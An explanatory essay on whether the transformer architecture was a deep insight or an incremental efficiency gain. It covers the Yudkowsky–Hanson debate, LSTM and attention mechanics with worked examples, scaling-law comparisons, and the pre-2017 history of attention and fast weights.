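# Whether the transformer counts as a deep architectural insight

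## What is in dispute, and how a transformer differs from an LSTM

The transformer is a design for artificial neural networks, the trainable programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence. Eight researchers at Google introduced it in a 2017 paper on machine translation, *Attention Is All You Need*, and nearly all large language models since then have used it. A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before 2017, the leading language models were recurrent networks, which read a text token by token and carry a running summary, called the state, from each step to the next. The most successful of these designs was the long short-term memory, or LSTM. A transformer processes a text with stacked layers, and in each layer an operation called attention gives every token direct access to the tokens before it, instead of access through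 a running summary.

People agree that the transformer won, but they dispute whether it was a decisive insight or one more efficiency gain that would have appeared in some other form if its eight inventors had worked on something else. The answer affects forecasts of AI progress. If single ideas can move AI a long way, a small group could find the next one and pull ahead of everybody else. If progress comes mostly from small efficiency gains and growing budgets, forecasts should depend mainly on budgets.

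### Two claims about insight

The disagreement is older than the transformer. Between 2008 and 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (a non-profit concerned with machine intelligence), argued with the economist Robin Hanson over whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. In *What Core Argument?* and the posts and live debate that followed, they gave opposite accounts of where progress in AI comes from.

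Yudkowsky wrote in December 2008 that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and that "Architecture is mostly about deep insights." His model case was the Bayes net, a graph that represents how facts about the world bear on one another, with probabilities attached. In June 2011, at a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street, he put a rough number on it. Having compared what cognitive science already understood with what it did not, he guessed that "about ten more insights" of that size stood between the field and an understanding of the human brain good enough to build one. He was sure that the number was neither one nor a thousand, and he said openly that this was intuition. (Later in the same debate he said that one or two architectural insights might be enough for a runaway AI. He took a related line in 2021 against the AI researcher Paul Christiano, an exchange that *Yudkowsky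 Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts.)

Hanson answered by comparing minds to cities. A planner could build a city in the desert with better roads and subways than New York's, but hardly anyone would move there, because what makes a city good is the mass of people and particular things already in it. He thought minds were also mostly content, with a modest contribution from structure. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after the live debate, Hanson (2011) called powerful architectural insights "quite rare". He credited most AI successes to cheaper hardware, which let people run old methods with more computing power, and the recent big ones to the patient combination of many small contributions. "New architecture deserves only small credit for recent success," he concluded. He also repeated a saying among older AI researchers that a new architecture is almost always a rearrangement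 of old ones.

Yudkowsky meant the design of a whole mind, and Hanson was willing to count architecture as content if it came in a great many small pieces. Neither was talking about the wiring of neural networks in particular, so the transformer can't settle their argument. But it can be used to test one part of it, which is whether a compact idea about structure has moved AI a long way.

The transformer is the obvious candidate for that test because it appeared after both men had committed to their positions, and the field then widely adopted it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective, says AI has standardized on this one architecture to a very great degree, so that an improvement to it helps with speech, images and text alike. The retrospective counts this convergence as a success for Hanson, who had predicted it. The transformer also replaced an architecture that did the same job,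 so researchers can train both on the same text and compare them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, using eight graphics processors over three days. They wanted to know whether AI methods improve through many small advances or a few large ones, and they credit the switch from LSTM to transformer with the largest gain of all the advances they reviewed. If even this switch turns out to offer only a moderate saving that several alternatives could also provide, Yudkowsky's side will have trouble finding a better example among the architectures of the period.

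### How an LSTM processes a text

An LSTM holds two lists of numbers. The cell state, c, is its longer-term store, and the hidden state, h, is what it passes to the rest of the network. Both usually start at zero. When the token at position t arrives, the network looks up x_t, the list of numbers that stands for that token, and uses it to update c and h.

It combines x_t with the previous hidden state h_(t−1) four times over, each time with a different set of learned weights. Three of the results go through a function that squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1. These are the gates: the forget gate f_t, the input gate i_t and the output gate o_t. The fourth result goes through a function with a range from −1 to 1 and becomes the candidate g_t, the new material that the network might store. Then comes the update, which works entry by entry:

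`c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t`

The forget gate sets how much of the old value to keep, and the input gate sets how much of the candidate to add. If an entry of the cell state is 0.8, with a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.2 and a candidate of −0.5, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62. The output gate then sets how much of the cell state to expose, giving h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t), where tanh is the same −1 to 1 function. To predict the next token, the network turns h_t into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

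Suppose one entry of c records whether a quotation is open. While the quotation runs, the network keeps that entry's forget gate near 1 and its input gate near 0, so the value barely changes. At the closing mark, the forget gate drops and the entry clears. Small differences in the forget gate have a large effect over many tokens. After fifty tokens, a gate held at 0.9 leaves about half a percent of the original value, while a gate held at 0.99 leaves about 60 percent.

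The plus sign in the update is the clever part. Earlier recurrent networks pushed the whole state through a fresh transformation at every step, and the training signal, which has to travel back along the same path, tended to die out or blow up on the way. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who published the LSTM in 1997, gave the signal a route that consists mostly of addition. (The forget gate came a few years later.)

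This design limits both memory and speed. An LSTM of width 256 must store everything it will need from earlier tokens in 512 numbers, whether it has read ten tokens or ten thousand. It also cannot start processing a token until it has finished the previous one, even in training, when the whole text is available from the start.

### What a transformer layer does

A transformer also begins by turning each token into a list of numbers. It adds information about position, since attention by itself does not account for word order. The lists then pass through a stack of layers with the same structure.

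Each layer has two parts. The first, self-attention, compares a query from each position with a key at every position it can access. Better matches get larger weights, and the position receives the weighted average of the vectors stored at those positions. In a language model, each position can access only itself and earlier positions, because otherwise the model could copy the next token instead of predicting it. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel with different learned weights. The second part, a feed-forward unit, is a small network applied to each position separately. The layer adds each part's output to its input, rescales the numbers to keep them in a workable range, and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer's output is converted into probabilities for the next token, as in an LSTM.

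To predict "tune" after "The violin that Marta's brother bought in Prague was out of", a transformer can put a large weight on "violin", nine words back, and retrieve information from it in one step. An LSTM must have kept information about the violin in its state through every word in between, before anything in the text showed what would be needed.

Direct access to earlier tokens takes memory and computation. After processing ten thousand tokens, a transformer must store key and value vectors for all of them in every layer. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the length, from about half a million pairs for a thousand tokens to about fifty million for ten thousand. But no position in a layer depends on another position's result in the same layer, so the hardware can compute all of them at once during training.

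The transformer differs from a plain LSTM in using attention, having no recurrence and stacking many layers. Before 2017, researchers had already built LSTMs with several layers and added attention to recurrent networks for translation. Comparing a finished transformer with a plain LSTM cannot show how much each feature contributes to the difference in performance, so it does not justify crediting attention alone.

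### Putting a number on the difference

Researchers compare language models by their loss, the average error of their predictions. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token before seeing it. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and one in twenty gives about 3.0. A lower loss is better, but no model reaches zero, because people's next words are not fully predictable. Gundlach and colleagues put the lowest possible loss at 1.9 for the web text they used. The loss above this floor is called the reducible loss, because a better model can remove it.

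Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the network) times the number of training tokens. A network with 10 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens therefore uses about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, a tiny fraction of what today's leading models use.

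As training compute increases, the loss falls along a surprisingly regular curve called the scaling law. The reducible loss is usually written as A × C^(−α), where C is training compute, A is a constant, and the scaling exponent α determines how fast the loss falls. On logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line with slope −α.

The compute multiplier, also called the compute-equivalent gain, measures how much better a new design is by how many times as much compute the old design needs to reach the same loss. If the old design needs 10^18 FLOP to reach a loss of 3.5 and the new one needs 10^17, the multiplier is 10. It may be different at other losses, which is why Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute.

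### A constant gain, a steeper curve, a plateau

In the simplest case the multiplier is the same everywhere. The two lines on the logarithmic chart are parallel, and the old design needs ten times as much compute at every level of quality. Most refinements to the transformer since 2017 seem to give this kind of constant gain. Gundlach and colleagues trained a modern transformer and a "retro" one with four components returned to an early style, and the exponents were 0.093 and 0.089, which are nearly the same slope. A constant gain can be worth a lot of money, but growth in compute eventually exceeds it. The same paper cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year, a rate that matches a constant multiplier of 8 in roughly eighteen months.

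A steeper exponent matters more than a constant gain, because its multiplier grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.067 for their LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. On those slopes, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times more compute with the transformer and about 31,000 times more with the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows eighteenfold over that range. These figures are extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiment had 29 million parameters. But they show why a test at a single small budget can mislead. A constant gain and a steeper curve look the same at one budget, and a design with a better slope could even start out behind.

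An architecture may not be able to change the exponent at all. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, and that details of architecture and data change only the coefficients, the constant part of the gain. In one of these mechanisms, a transformer's layers behave like an ensemble whose errors average out, so loss falls in inverse proportion to depth. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts the exponent, when training text is the bottleneck, from two properties of the language: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. The predictions match experiments on two text collections.

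This is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that the transformer changed the slope of the scaling curve. Cagnetta and colleagues tested their theory on GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models, which are both transformers. Liu and Gore make their claim about current large language models, and they allow that a better class of models, with better exponents, may exist. Even if no tweak to a transformer changes its slope, an LSTM could have a different one. An LSTM that cannot use distant context might well miss gains that the statistics of the language make possible.

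A growing multiplier isn't proof of a deep idea either. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a recipe for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training text, and in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected it in favour of more text. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at large budgets, the benefit of this correction grows with the budget, even though it changed only how the compute was divided and not the architecture.

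In a plateau, the old design stops improving at some level that the new one passes, and no amount of compute will close the gap. The multiplier at that point is undefined or, loosely speaking, infinite. Only a plateau is plainly a difference in kind, because any finite multiplier is consistent with the claim that the transformer was "only" more efficient. A constant gain or a steeper exponent changes how much compute a result takes. That amount can still grow beyond what anyone on Earth could supply, which would finish the old design for practical purposes even if it catches up on paper.

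The small experiments show no sign that the LSTM's average loss has a higher floor than the transformer's. When Gundlach and colleagues let the floor vary in their fits, it came out close to 1.9 for the LSTM and for both transformers. But they trained on sequences of 128 tokens, about a paragraph, which is unlikely to exceed what a fixed-size state can hold. A model's average loss can also keep improving while the model fails completely at a particular task, such as retrieving a name from forty pages back.

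### What to ask of each part

Attention, training without recurrence, and the stack of layers may deserve very different amounts of credit, and there are three things to find out about each.

One dispute is whether the transformer was new. Hanson's veteran AI researchers would predict that it was not, and that "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) rearranged parts that other people had made. A rearrangement can still be an insight if nobody saw beforehand that the parts would work so well together or that one of them could be left out, but then the credit is for the combination.

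Another dispute is over how large the gain was, and whether it was constant, grew with scale, or got past a plateau. The gains from separate parts do not simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the individual gains of the changes that lead from their LSTM to their modern transformer, they got 21.7, but when they measured all the changes together at small scale, they got 7.9. Some of the improvements evidently overlapped, so a figure for one part always depends on what else was in the network at the time. It also depends on the baseline. The same paper follows a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a common refinement in which each token uses only some of the parameters. The efficiency of that series grows about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers.

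The last and hardest question is whether another design could have done the same job. A new part that brings a large gain may still not matter much to the course of events if two or three other designs would have brought most of that gain a year later. Today's rivals are evidence on this question, though their designers could learn from the transformer. The LSTM's record is also incomplete, because researchers largely stopped working on it. Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on how to scale LSTMs, and they concede that extensive tuning might narrow the gap they measured or even change its slope. As a precedent, they note that researchers long considered SGD, a simple training procedure, inherently worse for transformers than its successor Adam, until a 2025 study got the two nearly level by choosing the right settings.

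## Attention: how it works and who had it before 2017

Attention gave the 2017 paper its title, and of the transformer's parts it has the longest history. The whole operation fits on one line. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote it as

`Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d_k) V`

and called it scaled dot-product attention. By 2015 other researchers were using nearly all of that line in translation systems, and back in 1991 one of the two inventors of the LSTM had published a method that turned out to be a close mathematical relative. The case for the transformer as an insight therefore can't rest on the formula. It has to rest on what its inventors did with it.

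### One position, step by step

At each position in the text, a layer receives a vector (a list of numbers) from the layer below. It multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine the weights used to average the values. A key works like the label on a drawer, and a value like the contents. The labels are learned in training, which adjusts the three matrices until the matches between queries and keys help the predictions. In the formula, Q, K and V are tables with one row per position, and d_k is the number of entries in each key.

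Take a text of three tokens, "violin out of", and suppose that the model has to predict the fourth, "tune", from the third position. Real keys have dozens of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The query at "of" is (2, 1), and the keys and values are:

| Token | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| violin | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| out | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| of | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The network first takes the dot product of the query and each key by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4 for "violin", 1 for "out" and 2 for "of". Because the keys have two entries, the network then divides each result by √2, which gives 2.83, 0.71 and 1.41.

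Softmax turns these scores into weights. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 16.92, 2.03 and 4.11, and divides each result by their total, 23.06. The weights are 0.734, 0.088 and 0.178. They are all positive and add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values:

`0.734 × (3, 0) + 0.088 × (0, 2) + 0.178 × (1, 1) = (2.38, 0.35)`

Most of this comes from "violin". The same calculation at "out" would cover only "violin" and "out", because a language model sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero.

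Attention uses a weighted average of the values, so every small change to a query or key shifts the output a little. Gradient descent, the standard training method, relies on such shifts to make many small corrections to the learned numbers. Taking only the best-matching value would be simpler, but a slight change to a matrix would then usually leave the output unchanged and occasionally switch it from one token to another, so gradient descent would have no slope to follow.

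The division by √d_k also helps training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. In the original transformer d_k was 64, so scores would typically be around 8 in size, and a gap of 8 between two scores means a ratio of about 3,000 to 1 between their weights. Softmax would give almost all the weight to one token, and small changes in the scores would barely change the weights. Dividing by 8 brings the scores back to a size of about 1. Vaswani and colleagues only suspected that large scores were the reason unscaled dot products had done worse than a slower scoring method when keys were long.

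### Several heads, and a code for position

A single attention head computes one weighted average for each word, so if predicting the next word requires both the subject of the sentence and the tense of an earlier verb, the head has to blend the two. With several heads, the transformer can keep them separate. The vectors in the standard 2017 model had 512 entries, and each of its eight heads used its own learned matrices to produce queries, keys and values with 64 entries. The layer then joined the eight outputs end to end and multiplied the result by another learned matrix. This required about as much computation as a single head at full width.

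Using several attention heads instead of one gave a modest gain. Vaswani and colleagues tested different numbers of heads on English-to-German translation, measured in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with human ones. One head scored 24.9, eight heads scored 25.8, and thirty-two heads, each very narrow, scored 25.4. The heads specialized to some extent. In one example, several heads in the fifth layer linked the word "making" to "more difficult" later in the sentence, and two others appeared to link "its" to the noun it stood for.

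Because attention ignores word order, the transformer adds to each token's vector a second vector that depends only on its position:

`PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d))`

`PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d))`

Here pos is the position, d is the width of the vector, and i numbers the pairs of entries in it. Each pair acts like the hand of a clock. The fastest hand goes round once in about six tokens, and the slowest in about 63,000. Moving three tokens turns a given hand by the same angle anywhere in the text, and Vaswani and colleagues hoped this would help the network learn relations such as "three words back". They also tried letting the network learn a vector for each position. That version scored 25.7, against 25.8 with sines and cosines, so the sines and cosines weren't essential.

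### From pen strokes to translation

The line of work that led to the transformer began with *Generating Sequences with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), in which Alex Graves trained an LSTM to turn typed text into handwritten pen strokes. The network had to keep track of which letter it was drawing, so at each step it produced a set of bell curves positioned along the text and received a sum of the characters, each weighted by the height of the curves at its position. This was already a learned weighted sum over stored items, trained by gradient descent. But the weights came from the positions of the curves rather than from matching against the characters themselves, and the curves could only move forward. That works for handwriting, where the letters come in order, but translation often has to reorder words.

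Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added the matching step in September 2014, in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Neural translation systems at the time used one recurrent network to compress the source sentence into a single vector and another to write the translation from it. Their system instead kept a vector for every source word. Before writing each word of the translation, it scored these vectors against the current state of the second network, applied softmax to the scores, and used the results as weights to average the vectors. When both kinds of system were trained on sentences of up to fifty words, the new one scored 26.8 BLEU on English-to-French translation, compared with 17.8 for the older kind.

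This is attention in the modern sense, with weights that depend on content. Both networks were still recurrent, however, and attention ran only from one sentence to another. A small neural network computed the scores. In 2015 Minh-Thang Luong, Hieu Pham and Christopher Manning tried replacing it with plain dot products, which the transformer also uses. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that their attention was identical to existing dot-product attention except for the scaling factor.

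Bahdanau later described the discovery in an email that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published in December 2024. He was an intern in Bengio's laboratory and doubted that one vector could hold a whole sentence. The idea came partly from translation exercises at school, where his eyes had gone back and forth between the two texts. It worked at the first attempt. Bengio contributed the word "attention" in one of the last rounds of editing. Cho gave a matching account on the SuperDataScience podcast episode *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI*. He recalled that Bahdanau came in one morning with the idea and explained it on paper, and that he sensed at once it would work. Bahdanau himself called the idea nearly obvious and thought that others would soon have found it, once processors were fast enough for people to take such networks seriously.

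Others found the same operation within weeks. In October 2014 Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka published the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate table of memory vectors. It compared a query with every row, applied softmax to the scores, and read out the weighted average of the rows. It could also write to the table. Their goal was different, as they wanted a neural network that could learn simple algorithms such as copying and sorting. Their machine processed its input one step at a time and had a fixed number of memory rows.

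The same month, Jason Weston, Sumit Chopra and Antoine Bordes at Facebook introduced memory networks, which answered questions by picking out relevant sentences from a stored list. Each choice was all-or-nothing, so they needed training data that marked the right sentences. In 2015 Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced this choice with softmax and a weighted average. Their version came close to the transformer. It scored matches with dot products, used one set of vectors for matching and another for content, encoded order, and repeated the operation over several layers without using a recurrent network to read word by word. But each question produced a single query, only that query changed from layer to layer, and the stored sentences never exchanged information. In a 2016 follow-up, Alexander Miller and colleagues named the two sets keys and values and let them hold different things.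 For example, a key could be a stretch of words from an encyclopedia article, and its value could be the film that the stretch was about.

### Attention within one text

Self-attention, in which the queries come from the same text as the keys and values, appeared in 2016, when Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata put it inside an LSTM. Their network kept the states from all earlier words. At each new word, it computed a weighted average of those states and used it in the LSTM's update in place of the single previous state. The network could therefore use the state from any earlier word directly, but it still had to process the words in order because the weights at each word depended on the result at the word before.

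Ankur Parikh, Oscar Täckström, Dipanjan Das and Jakob Uszkoreit, all at Google, built a model without a recurrent network to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The model softly matched each word of one sentence against the words of the other, compared the matched pairs in a small network, added up the results and chose a label. An optional extra step applied self-attention within each sentence. The basic version ignored word order, yet it equalled or beat the best results of the time with nearly ten times fewer parameters than earlier systems. But choosing among three labels is much easier than generating a sentence, and the model made only one pass of matching, while a transformer stacks many.

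Uszkoreit connects this work directly to the transformer. In their note on contributions, Vaswani and colleagues credit him with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention, and credit Noam Shazeer with the scaled dot product, the multiple heads and the fixed position code. They claim to have the first model that turns one sequence into another using only self-attention, without recurrence or convolution. Several translation systems had already avoided recurrence by using convolution, which combines neighbouring words.

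That claim is narrow, and it seems right. Of the smaller novelties, the scaling factor is a single division, and the sine-and-cosine position code did no better than learned position vectors, which others were already using. Multiple heads had partial precedents, including a sentence model published by Zhouhan Lin and colleagues in March 2017 that took several differently weighted averages of an LSTM's states. The transformer's main novelty was that attention became the only way for information to pass between positions. In every layer, each token has its own queries and receives a new vector, which is then used for matching in the next layer. The 2017 translation model also kept an attention step from the output sentence to the source sentence, which its inventors acknowledged was modelled on earlier systems. Later language models dropped that step and kept the self-attention.

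### Fast weights and the dispute over priority

The oldest candidate is Schmidhuber's *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (1991), though nobody has shown that any of these systems grew out of it. The paper describes a "slow" network that receives each input and learns to compute changes to the weights of a "fast" network. The fast network's weights then act as a short-term memory, whereas an ordinary network's weights are fixed after training. To avoid a separate output for every weight, the slow network can produce two short vectors, called FROM and TO, and the change to each weight is the product of one entry from each vector.

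Both experiments were tiny. In one, the fast network had three inputs and one output, and had to switch on at the first "B" after an "A". It learned this in 800 steps with the FROM and TO vectors, and in 300 with a separate output for each weight. In the other, it learned to remember which of three slots a driver had parked in. Schmidhuber proposed the method as a replacement for recurrent networks. He made the same case in a 1992 article, *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, noting that a single weight might store information that would otherwise need a whole unit.

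In today's vocabulary FROM is the key, TO is the value, and the fast network's input is the query. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that the match can be exact. If W is the matrix of fast weights, v the value, k the key and q the query, the system computes

`W_t = W_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ` and `y_t = W_t q_t`

Since W starts at zero, it is the sum of all the products so far, and the output is the sum of the stored values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. This is attention without the softmax. In the violin example, W has the rows (7, 0) and (1, 2) after three tokens, and multiplying it by the query (2, 1) gives (14, 4). Weighting the values directly by the raw scores 4, 1 and 2 gives `4 × (3, 0) + 1 × (0, 2) + 2 × (1, 1)`, which is also (14, 4). The two calculations agree for any text.

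The equivalence also shows what the 1991 method lacked. W has a fixed size, four entries here whether the text has three tokens or three million, and values stored under similar keys get mixed together. Schlag and colleagues showed that once a text has more tokens than a key has entries, the keys cannot all be at right angles, so some values must interfere. Softmax attention keeps every key and value, and it can also put most of the weight on one value. Without softmax, "violin" gets 4/7 of the total weight, or 57 percent, and doubling the length of the query leaves that share unchanged. With softmax, the same doubling raises its share from 73 to 93 percent. Irie and Gershman (2025), in the primer *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, conclude that without such a sharp retrieval function, even a memory that grows without limit does no more than a fixed-size one. They also report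 that the basic linear version performs far worse than softmax attention in practice, though later refinements have improved on it.

Another, smaller difference is that the 1991 experiments used a squashing function to keep every fast weight between 0 and 1 after each update, so the weights were no longer a simple sum of the updates. The exact equivalence needs a purely additive update, which Irie and Gershman attribute to the 1992 article.

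Schmidhuber has argued publicly that fast weights were an early form of the transformer, and his case is better than his critics sometimes allow. Earlier proposals for fast-changing weights, by Christoph von der Malsburg in 1981 and by Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut in 1987, gave a network no way to learn what to store. Schmidhuber's network learned this by gradient descent, as transformers do. He also saw that his scheme was a special case of a broader class of systems, described at the end of the 1991 paper, in which one trainable function writes to a memory and another retrieves from it, as in softmax attention.

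But a 2021 proof that two formulas agree is no evidence that one led to the other in 2014 or 2017. Bahdanau said that his group came to attention independently. None of the transformer paper's forty references is about fast weights, though Schmidhuber co-wrote two of them, both about recurrent networks. The missing citations don't settle the matter, since people pick up ideas without remembering where. Researchers were also working on fast weights again by then. *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016), by Jimmy Ba, Hinton and colleagues, compared them with Neural Turing Machines and memory networks, and Irie and Gershman point out that it already contained the derivation linking them to attention. But by 2016 softmax attention had been standard in translation research for more than a year, so this renewed work can't have been its source.

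Equivalence is also a poor rule for awarding priority because it would credit work from before 1991 too. Storing pairs as a sum of products goes back to the associative memories of the 1960s and 1970s, and Irie and Gershman trace the algebra linking the two forms to a 1964 result by Mark Aizerman and colleagues on an early type of neural network. *Five Months in Munich*, an essay on Schmidhuber's work of that period, concludes that the transformer was not simply invented in 1991, but that its mathematical ancestry goes back further than the usual citations suggest. That seems fair. Schmidhuber deserves credit for a learned key-value memory long before anyone else is known to have had one, though on the surviving evidence his work contributed little to the creation of the transformer.

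### Does a long lineage rule out an insight?

The history of attention supports the view of Hanson's veteran researchers that the transformer was largely a rearrangement of old parts. It could still be a deep insight, since hardly any insight is made of new parts. The ideas people usually contrast with the transformer also combined older ones. Yudkowsky's own model case, the Bayes net, joined probability theory to diagrams of cause and effect that the geneticist Sewall Wright had been drawing since the 1920s. Schmidhuber's fast weights joined gradient descent to associative memories.

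It matters more whether anyone foresaw what the parts would do together. Bahdanau admitted in the same email that he had lacked the foresight to see attention as the core operation of a network, and recalled that when he read the transformer paper, he told his colleagues that recurrent networks were dead. Published results did not clearly show attention's potential either. In early 2017, *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling*, by Michał Daniluk and colleagues, described an LSTM language model that used attention with separate keys and values over its own recent outputs. The model mostly used the last five or so, and feeding in the last few outputs without any attention worked about as well. A few months before the transformer appeared, a reader could reasonably have concluded that attention had little left to offer language modelling.

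The case against calling the transformer a deep insight is that it was a short step from earlier work, some of it by the same people. Uszkoreit had helped to build a model without recurrence in 2016, and the obvious next thing to try was a harder task. The design also did not come from a single idea. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in *you could have invented transformers* that researchers found the transformer through a huge amount of trial and error and understood its working principles only afterwards. This fits the transformer paper's note on contributions, which credits Niki Parmar with testing "countless model variants". The process was much closer to Hanson's patient combination of small contributions than to Yudkowsky's few deep ideas.

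Removing the recurrent network was a simple idea that most experts had overlooked. Getting a network to translate well without it took multiple attention heads, position codes, scaling and a lot of tuning. Credit for attention itself belongs mainly to Bahdanau and his co-authors and, to a slightly lesser extent, to Graves's and Weston's groups. Credit for removing recurrence belongs to the 2017 paper, and the importance of that step depends on what it made possible.

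## Training without recurrence, and the first results in translation

By 2016, several research groups were looking for a way around the LSTM's token-by-token processing. Nobody disputes that removing the recurrent network from a translator made training faster, but the size of the benefit is much harder to determine. Readers of the 2017 paper's results have estimated the transformer's gain in translation at anywhere from nothing to a factor of more than 300, and within a year a recurrent translator with better training had matched the transformer.

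### Why an LSTM trains one token at a time

An LSTM multiplies the previous hidden state by its weight matrices to compute the gates, so it has to process tokens in order. The backward pass in training, which works out how to correct each weight, also goes one token at a time, from the last to the first. Extra layers add little time, because the second layer can process token 1 while the first processes token 2. An eight-layer LSTM needs about 1,007 steps to process a thousand tokens, while a six-layer transformer needs six, one per layer, for a text of any length that fits in memory.

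The transformer can train on every position in a text at once because the text already contains the tokens it has to predict. While it predicts token 2 from token 1, it can also predict token 500 from the 499 tokens before it, since it doesn't have to wait for its own earlier predictions. The trained model loses this advantage when it writes new text, because each token it chooses becomes part of the input for the next. It therefore generates one token at a time, as an LSTM does. Vaswani and colleagues listed making generation less sequential among their goals for future research.

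"Attention Is All You Need" compares layer types in a table, where n is the number of tokens, d is the width of the vectors and k is the number of neighbouring tokens that a convolution combines. The entries are growth rates, without constant factors.

| Layer | Operations | Steps in sequence | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² × d | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |
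| Convolutional | k × n × d² | constant | log_k(n) |
| Self-attention within a window of r tokens | r × n × d | constant | n / r |

The path length matters because the training signal has to travel along it, and Vaswani and colleagues argued that shorter paths make relations between distant words easier to learn. They suggested the windowed version in the last row for very long texts and planned to investigate it later.

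By the operation counts, self-attention needs less computation than recurrence whenever the text has fewer tokens than the vectors have entries. With vectors of 1,024 entries, it needs about a twentieth of the operations for a 50-token sentence and about ten times as many for 10,000 tokens. But this comparison leaves out most of the transformer layer. If d is the number of entries in each vector, producing the queries, keys and values, joining the heads and running the feed-forward unit take about 12 × d² multiplications per token in the 2017 design, while an LSTM layer of the same width takes about 8 × d². At a width of 1,024, the part of the transformer layer that grows with the square of the text's length exceeds the rest only beyond around 6,000 tokens. For a typical sentence, a transformer layer therefore does more arithmetic than an LSTM layer, but it saves time in training because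 each token doesn't have to wait for the previous one to be processed.

### What an operation count leaves out

The chips that train these networks, graphics processors or GPUs, are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once. If a network's computation is a series of small jobs that each need the previous result, much of the chip sits idle. Training compute, measured in FLOP, counts operations but not idle time. Suppose two networks each need 10^18 operations to reach the same loss, on a chip capable of 10 trillion per second. One uses 50 percent of the chip's capacity and finishes in a little over two days. The other uses 5 percent and takes 23 days. The compute multiplier between them is exactly 1, even though the second takes ten times as long to train.

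The actual difference in translation was smaller. Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, compared a large transformer with an LSTM translator of almost the same size. A forward pass over one sentence pair took 31.2 billion operations in the transformer and 28.1 billion in the LSTM. In training, each GPU processed 50 pairs per second with the transformer and 30 with the LSTM. Multiplying these figures gives 1.56 trillion operations per second for the transformer and 0.84 trillion for the LSTM, so each GPU did nearly twice as much arithmetic per second with the transformer. The ratio is rough, because the operation counts assume sentences of 50 tokens and leave out the backward pass. It also depends on model size. A smaller transformer in the same tests reached only 0.99 trillion, presumably because its smaller matrices used less of the GPU's capacity.

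An LSTM does as well as this because engineers can feed it many sentences at once. Chen and colleagues used batches of 4,096 sentence pairs spread over 32 GPUs, and at each step each GPU could process the next token of all its sentences together. But the sentences have to fit in memory. Fewer long texts fit, as Vaswani and colleagues pointed out, so more of the chip sits idle. Recurrence should therefore slow training more on book chapters than on sentences, which makes sentence translation a fairly easy test for it.

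### Others had the same aim

Researchers were trying to avoid the wait before the transformer, mostly with convolution. A convolutional layer can process all positions at once, but connecting distant words takes a stack of layers. Gehring, Auli and Grangier (2016), in *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation*, worked out that with windows of k tokens, connecting the two ends of a sentence of n tokens takes (n − 1) / (k − 1) layers, rounded up. With a window of three tokens, a sentence of fifty therefore needs 25 layers, compared with 50 steps for a recurrent network. Their model used convolution only to read the source sentence and kept a recurrent network to write the translation.

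*Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues, 2016) presented ByteNet, a translation system built at DeepMind. It needed fewer layers because its windows had gaps. If the gap doubles from one layer to the next, five layers with windows of three tokens span 63 tokens. ByteNet worked letter by letter, and its running time grew only in proportion to the length of the text. It beat comparable recurrent systems at character-level translation from English to German, but systems that worked with words or pieces of words still scored higher.

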